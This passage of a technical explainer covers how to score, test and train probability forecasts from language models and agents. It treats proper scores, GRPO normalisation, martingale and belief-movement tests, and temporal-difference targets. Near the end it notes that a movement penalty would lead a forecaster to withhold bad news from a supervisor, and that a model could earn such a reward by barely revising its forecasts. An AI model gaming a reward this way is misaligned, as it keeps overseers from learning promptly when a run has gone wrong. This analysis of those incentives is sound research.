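The notebook let the model carry its beliefs and evidence from one date to the next, but didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model got no credit for notes that improved a later forecast. Rewarding forecasts separately could be useful for agents that act, since they would get less credit for early actions that only make their later forecasts easier.

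To measure separately how much training improved the model's search for evidence and its use of that evidence, the researchers saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found and gave them to four models that could not search. All four did better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model did better than the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. About four fifths of the total improvement of 0.074 therefore came from using the evidence better, and one fifth from finding better evidence. The trained model was better by 0.035 even without any articles, so it had also learned to give better probabilities when it has little information.

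### How a training method can distort a proper score

A proper reward doesn't guarantee honest reports if the training method rescales it. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times and learns to favour answers that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average is harmless, but the standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which scales the reward by an amount that depends on the outcome.

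With a yes-or-no question and the Brier loss, suppose that the group's reports lie close together around p. The standard deviation of their scores is then proportional to 1 − p if the answer is yes and to p if it is no. Dividing by it gives the two outcomes different weights, so the formula for p* from the previous section applies. Training pushes the reports towards

qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

If the model correctly reports 0.7, this target is 0.84. As the reports rise, so does the target, eventually to 1. Ye and colleagues prove a more general result for several outcomes, where the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts too extreme. Whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, both scores got worse, while accuracy hardly changed. They therefore left the division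 out of their main training.

### Comparing proper scores as rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues also left it out of *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They compared five strictly proper scores as rewards, but scored only one final report for each question. They trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B that differed only in the reward, using 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, and tested them on 965 others, with five answers per question. The forecasts looked 7 to 90 days ahead.

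Besides the log and Brier scores, they used two members of the beta family and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Brier losses here are on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Reward | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
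| Beta, α = 2 and β = 8 | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta, α = β = 8 | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No extra training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five versions had a significantly lower Brier loss than the untrained model. The log and Brier versions each did best on their own score, but their Brier losses differed by only 0.0005, whereas training lowered the loss by about 0.021. The main comparison used a single training run per reward, so differences that small may be due to chance.

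The beta score with α = β = 8 did clearly worse on calibration. Its weight at a threshold of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so training gave the model little reward for distinguishing a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent one. Low probabilities were especially important because only 28.5 percent of the test events happened. This version also wrote by far the longest answers, averaging about 2,700 tokens compared with about 360 for the spherical version, so the amount of computing differed too. In theory, the same report is best under all five scores, but with limited training a model learns mostly where errors noticeably change its reward.

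## Checking whether the revisions themselves are reasonable

All the scores so far compare a report with the outcome, so the evaluator has to wait for it. Some faults show up earlier, in how the reports change. If an agent's confidence tends to fall during a run, its early and later reports can't all be right.

### Why honest revisions average zero

Imagine 1,000 runs with the same history up to step 4 and a true success probability of 0.6, so that 600 of them will succeed. At step 5 the runs receive different news. For 500 of them the probability is now 0.8, and for the other 500 it is 0.4. The news sorts the runs into groups, but it doesn't change how many will succeed (400 + 200 = 600), so the average of the new probabilities is still 0.6. In symbols,

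E[q_{t+1} | H_t] = E[P(Y = 1 | H_{t+1}) | H_t] = P(Y = 1 | H_t) = q_t

The average honest revision is zero, which is the martingale property. This also holds within any group of runs that an observer picks using the history up to step t, such as runs where the forecast is high or has just risen.

The property concerns the average revision, not how often forecasts rise or fall. If an agent has ten steps left and a 5 percent chance of a fatal error at each, its honest forecast of success is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. After the next step, the forecast rises to 0.630 in 95 percent of cases and drops to 0 in the rest. The direction of the revision is usually predictable, but the average revision is zero because the rare large drop cancels the frequent small gains.

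In the coding runs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, the estimates clearly violate the property, since on average they fell from each mid-run check to the next. To tell which estimates were wrong, the evaluator also needs the success rate, which shows that Claude Opus 4.5's first two mid-run estimates were too high on average and its third was too low.

### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

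An average revision of zero is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who overreacts equally to good and bad news also meets it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that can detect such overreaction. They define the movement of a forecast sequence as the sum of its squared revisions, and the uncertainty of a forecast F as F(1 − F), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For honest forecasts, the expected movement between any two steps equals the expected fall in uncertainty between them.

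The proof takes two lines. Since q_{t+1} averages q_t,

expected movement = E[(q_{t+1} − q_t)²] = E[q_{t+1}²] − q_t²

expected fall in uncertainty = q_t − q_t² − (E[q_{t+1}] − E[q_{t+1}²]) = E[q_{t+1}²] − q_t²

Adding up the steps extends the equality to the whole run. Once the outcome is known, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement from the first report to the outcome is F_1(1 − F_1).

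In the two-step run from earlier sections, the honest forecast starts at 0.5 and then moves to either 0.7 or 0.3. The first revision has a movement of 0.2² = 0.04. From 0.7, the forecast ends at 1 with probability 0.7 and at 0 with probability 0.3, so the expected movement is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The expected movement from 0.3 is the same. The total expected movement is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.5 × 0.5. The next table compares this forecaster with four others on the same runs.

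| Forecaster | Expected movement | Initial uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Overreacts: 0.5, then 1 or 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 2.20 |
| Underreacts: 0.5, then 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Opens too high: 0.8, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| Never revises: 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The fourth forecaster's second report is honest, but she had to correct a bad first report. That correction makes her movement too large, so she looks as if she overreacts.

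For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(2F_t − 1)(F_t − F_{t+1})

This expression is positive when a forecast moves towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away, so the test measures whether forecasts return to the middle more often than they should. It can't detect unjustified moves from 0.5, because the expression is zero there whatever the next report is. A forecaster who always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 for no reason would pass the test on that revision. The evaluator can detect this by adding the outcome to the end of each sequence, because the step from 0.75 to the outcome would then have too much movement.

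The evaluator has to include each run's outcome as the final value in its forecast series as soon as the run ends. Suppose every run has a 0.6 chance of success, successful runs finish at step 10, and the rest continue. An honest forecaster reports 0.6 through step 10 and 0 from step 11. If the evaluator looks only at runs that have a report at step 11, every revision is a drop of 0.6, so the movement is 0.36 while uncertainty falls by only 0.24. If she also counts the finished runs as having moved from 0.6 to 1, the average movement is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, which equals the average fall in uncertainty, as it should.

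### How much one run can prove

Forecaster B in the first section reported 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 on a run that succeeded. The movement is 0.75² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 1.06, about 22 times the initial uncertainty of 0.05. This does not show that B was wrong, because the equality holds only on average. An honest forecaster who starts at 0.95 will have far less movement than 0.05 on most runs and far more on a few.

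An honest forecaster can have only a limited share of such runs. Movement is never negative, so if it were 1.06 or more in a share p of runs, the average would be at least 1.06p. That average must equal the unrounded initial uncertainty, 0.0475, so p is at most about 4.5 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, B's sequence would just count as evidence against honest forecasting, provided the evaluator had chosen the run in advance. If the evaluator picked it out of 200 runs because it looked jumpy, it would be almost no evidence, since an honest forecaster could produce up to nine like it.

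Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in the draft *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show how cautious this reasoning is. For a forecaster who starts at 0.5, it gives a 5 percent cut-off at a movement of 5. A more complicated proof lowers the cut-off to 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true value is near 1.31.

No single run can show that a forecaster moves too little. A forecast that rises from 0.5 to 1 in 100 equal steps has a movement of only 0.0025. Such a forecast could still be honest if each step carried a small risk of failure and no failure occurred.

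With many runs, the evaluator can average movement minus the fall in uncertainty and check whether the average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 12 runs if forecasts start at 0.5 but more than 60 if they start at 0.95. This threshold is the minimum for the statistics to behave properly, and detecting a moderate bias takes more data. In their simulations, a forecaster who gave each piece of evidence 20 percent too much weight failed the test 23 percent of the time with 30 runs and 62 percent with 100. With 100 runs, a test of whether each revision tends to reverse the previous one detected the same bias only 14 percent of the time.

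### People, markets and a baseball algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 people. Movement was 20 percent larger than the fall in uncertainty. Some people also seem consistently more prone to this excess movement than others. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, a person's excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half.

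Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to the ideal, with 5 percent too much movement. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from similar situations in past games, and its estimates had 7 percent too little movement. That error is small, but with 11,753 games there is little doubt that it exists.

An overall ratio near 1 can result from two opposite errors cancelling out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) reports an experiment in which 500 people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The switch came at evidence that should move a belief from 0.5 to about 0.64. Option prices on the S&P 500 share index followed a similar pattern. They moved too much while the expiry date was far away and news meant little, but in the last two weeks movement was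 no larger than the fall in uncertainty, and sometimes smaller. An evaluator of agents should therefore run the test separately for early and late steps, as Lin and colleagues recommend for calibration.

Community forecasts on Metaculus also seem to move somewhat too much. In data on 5,335 questions from March 2023, the average movement in the second half of each question's life was 0.0238, while uncertainty fell by 0.0191, a ratio of 1.25. For the 199 questions about artificial intelligence, the ratio was 1.52. These ratios come without standard errors, so they are only suggestive. Tests on individual questions were mostly far from significant (the average p-value was 0.43), but each question has so little movement that these results are very weak evidence about all the questions together. A community forecast can also move because different people take part, even if nobody changes their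 mind.

On 1,374 resolved questions, forecasts that moved more had worse Brier losses, with a correlation of 0.26. Hard questions increase both movement and loss, so this correlation doesn't show that updating makes forecasts worse. An honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 and an expected movement of 0.25 on the way to the outcome, while for an honest forecast of 0.95 both are about 0.05. Surprising news also increases both, because it overturns a forecast that may have been reasonable.

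### Language models that talk themselves into a belief

The Martingale Score, which He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Martingale Score*, checks whether revisions depend on the belief a model already holds. It is the slope M in the regression

revision = M × prior belief + constant + error

Honest forecasts give a slope, M, of zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He et al. call "belief entrenchment". If M is negative, beliefs drift back towards the middle.

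They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, questions from ChangeMyView (an internet forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions), and questions about whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of itself. They gave it no special instructions, told it to be critical of its opinion, or told it to argue only for the opinion it already held.

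With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. They averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.037 means that the expected revisions from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by only 0.03. That is small for one step, but a chain of reasoning has many steps. Asking the models to think critically had little effect on average.

In debate on forecasting questions, by contrast, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. Entrenchment therefore seems to depend on both the model and how it reasons.

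The reasoning models didn't state these probabilities themselves. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and filled in a probability after every step, and its prompt asked for its own view as "an independent third-party observer". The score may therefore show how a one-sided argument sways a reader, which could differ from what the reasoning model would have reported. GPT-4o also saw all the steps at once, so later steps could have influenced the probabilities it gave for earlier ones.

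He and colleagues hoped that the score could stand in for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. On forecasting questions, the combinations of model, prompt and method with slopes further from zero had worse Brier losses. Always reporting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. The typical loss was slightly below that at a slope of zero and above it at a slope of 0.04. But the relationship did not appear for paper acceptance decisions, the only other domain with known outcomes. He and colleagues suggest that these decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers, which is plausible but leaves forecasting as the only domain that supports the link. They also describe the link as causal. Their regressions control for the model, the prompt and the method, but bad reasoning could easily make a model both entrenched and inaccurate.

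### Agents choosing experiments

He and colleagues studied models that mostly reasoned without receiving anything new. An agent at work keeps getting new results, and in that setting *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. The study gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search problems such as finding the best mix of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model picked a small batch of experiments and then saw the results. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's reasoning and estimated how likely the agent thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be part of the best combination. These beliefs are about the options rather than the agent's chance of success, but they should have the martingale property too.

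The models revised their beliefs too much in every round, and their slopes were negative. This was true with the full chemical names, with neutral labels such as "ligand_1", and with the chemistry disguised as a choice among cars, trees and animals. The first revision was about three times as large as later ones. Inferring beliefs from the experiments the agents chose, instead of from their reasoning, led to the same conclusion.

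Akke and colleagues also found that both tests make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact if the evaluator's readings of its beliefs contain random error. If an agent believes 0.6 throughout a run but the readings bounce between 0.55 and 0.65, the evaluator measures movement even though the agent never revised its belief. Each measured revision includes the errors of two readings, so if the errors are independent with variance σ², they add 2σ² per revision to the measured movement, on average. With a standard error of 0.05 and 20 revisions, this adds 0.1, compared with an expected total of 0.25 for an honest forecast that starts at 0.5.

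The slope suffers from regression to the mean. A reading that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, so high readings tend to fall and low ones to rise. For a rational agent, the measured slope becomes

−σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is −0.038. That would be enough to hide the average entrenchment of 0.037 that He and colleagues found on forecasting questions. Their positive slopes may therefore be too small, and some of the negative ones may be noise. (The bias is weaker if the judge errs in the same direction throughout a run, because a constant error cancels out of the revisions.)

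Akke and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated agent that updated its beliefs correctly. They added about as much noise as they had found in the real data and computed both measures over 300 simulated searches.

| Simulated rational agent | Without correction | 95% interval | With correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.035 | −0.041 to −0.030 | +0.002 | −0.003 to +0.007 |
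| Excess movement per revision | +0.024 | +0.021 to +0.027 | −0.001 | −0.004 to +0.002 |

The slope correction uses the reading before the prior belief to isolate the part of that belief that isn't random error. This works because the earlier reading's error is unrelated to the errors in the revision. The movement correction estimates the noise from how strongly each revision reverses the one before, then subtracts it. This also removes some true overreaction, because an agent that really overshoots and then turns back looks just like noise. The models still overreacted after both corrections, which makes the finding more convincing.

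Augenblick and Rabin had already derived the 2σ² term and argued that it was too small to explain their results. To produce the 20 percent excess in the geopolitical data, people's reports would need random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.13 when their belief was near 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin also doubt that an evaluator should always remove such errors. If an agent reports 0.5 and then 0.7 when asked twice in the same situation, a supervisor who acts on its reports has a problem, whatever the agent actually believes.

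Rounding matters less, but its effect is hard to predict. In one simulation, rounding to the nearest 5 percent changed the ratio by only 0.001, while rounding to the nearest 10 percent raised it to 1.09. Agents that report only 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, as Gemma mostly did on Tau2-Bench, are rounding to the nearest 5 percent or more coarsely.

The two studies are compatible, because a model may become entrenched in its view when it has only its own arguments to consider and still overreact when results arrive. Akke and colleagues suggest this explanation, but nobody has tested the same models in both situations with the same corrected measures.

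### Passing the tests without forecasting well

A forecaster who always reports the overall success rate, like Anna in the first section, passes all of these tests. She never revises, so her revisions can't be predictable. Her only movement comes when the outcome arrives, and on average it equals her initial uncertainty. A forecaster who ignores half of the evidence but treats the other half correctly also passes. Augenblick and Rabin see this partly as an advantage, because someone who honestly missed a piece of news doesn't fail the tests. It is a serious limitation when choosing between forecasters, but a proper score can distinguish them. In the two-step run, the honest forecaster and the one who never revises both have a ratio of 1, but their average Brier losses are 0.23 and 0.25, respectively.

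A poor score can come from overreacting, underreacting or a bad first report, and the tests use the pattern of revisions to help tell these apart. They also work on unfinished runs, as long as the evaluator doesn't select runs by what happened after the first of the two reports.

It may be tempting to build the test into the score by penalising movement. This makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster who reported 0.5 now believes 0.7, and her loss is

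(F_2 − Y)² + λ(F_2 − 0.5)²

Her best report is (0.7 + 0.5λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.6 when the penalty has equal weight (λ = 1). The penalty gives her an incentive to hold back news, so a supervisor who needs to know that a run has gone wrong would hear about it late.

Penalising only movement in excess of the initial uncertainty doesn't help. Honest forecasts have no excess on average, but the initial uncertainty is fixed by the second step, so the forecaster can still lower her loss by moving less. With the same weight, her best report is 0.63.

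He et al. propose trying the Martingale Score as a training objective. A model could satisfy it perfectly by never revising its forecasts, so it would at least need to be combined with a proper score, and that combination could distort the reports in the way just described. Measuring the revisions only once training is finished avoids this problem.

### Training each forecast towards the next one

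The martingale property also suggests a way to train forecasters. Because the next honest forecast and the outcome have the same expected value, either can serve as the target for the present forecast. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, uses the next forecast. After each step, the learner changes F_t a little towards F_{t+1}:

new F_t = F_t + α(F_{t+1} − F_t)

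Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The last forecast has no forecast after it, so it moves towards the outcome Y. Over many runs, information from the outcomes spreads backwards, first to the last forecast, then to the one before it, and so on.

The next forecast is usually a less noisy target than the outcome. At the first step of the two-step run, the outcome is 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.25, while the next honest forecast is 0.7 or 0.3 and has a variance of 0.04. To estimate q_1 with a standard error of 0.05, a learner needs 100 runs if it averages outcomes but only 16 if it averages correct second forecasts.

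Training towards the next forecast saves data mainly when many runs pass through similar situations, because that forecast can then draw on earlier runs. Suppose 100 repair runs have reached a point where the test suite crashes, and 20 of them recovered. An agent now tries a new opening move, reaches the same point and happens to succeed. Training towards the outcome teaches the learner that the new move led to success, while training towards the next forecast teaches it that the move led to a situation with a 20 percent chance of success, which is probably closer to the truth. But if the new move has a lasting benefit that the learner's description of the crash leaves out, only the outcome contains evidence of it.

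Training an agent's early forecasts towards its late ones would also pass errors backwards. If the agent is overconfident late in its runs, as the agents tested by Lin and colleagues were, its early forecasts would become overconfident too. The last forecasts also need to be trained on real outcomes. Without them, a learner that reports 0.5 at every step has no error to correct, because its forecasts never change.

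Temporal-difference learning and the movement penalty both reduce the distance between neighbouring forecasts, but temporal-difference learning changes only the earlier forecast and treats the later one as fixed. A developer who instead rewarded a language model for small values of (F_{t+1} − F_t)² would be training both forecasts, and the model could earn the reward by keeping its later forecast close to its earlier one.

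Training every forecast towards the final outcome, as Ye and colleagues did, is noisier but safer, because an error at one step doesn't become the target for another. Developers can also choose a target in between:

target at step t = (1 − λ) × F_{t+1} + λ × (target at step t + 1)

The target at the last step is Y. With λ = 1, every forecast is trained on the outcome, and with λ = 0, each is trained on the next forecast. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight above.) A λ near 1 makes sense when runs take few resources to produce and the late forecasts are unreliable, and a lower λ makes sense when runs are long or scarce and the late forecasts have proved well calibrated.
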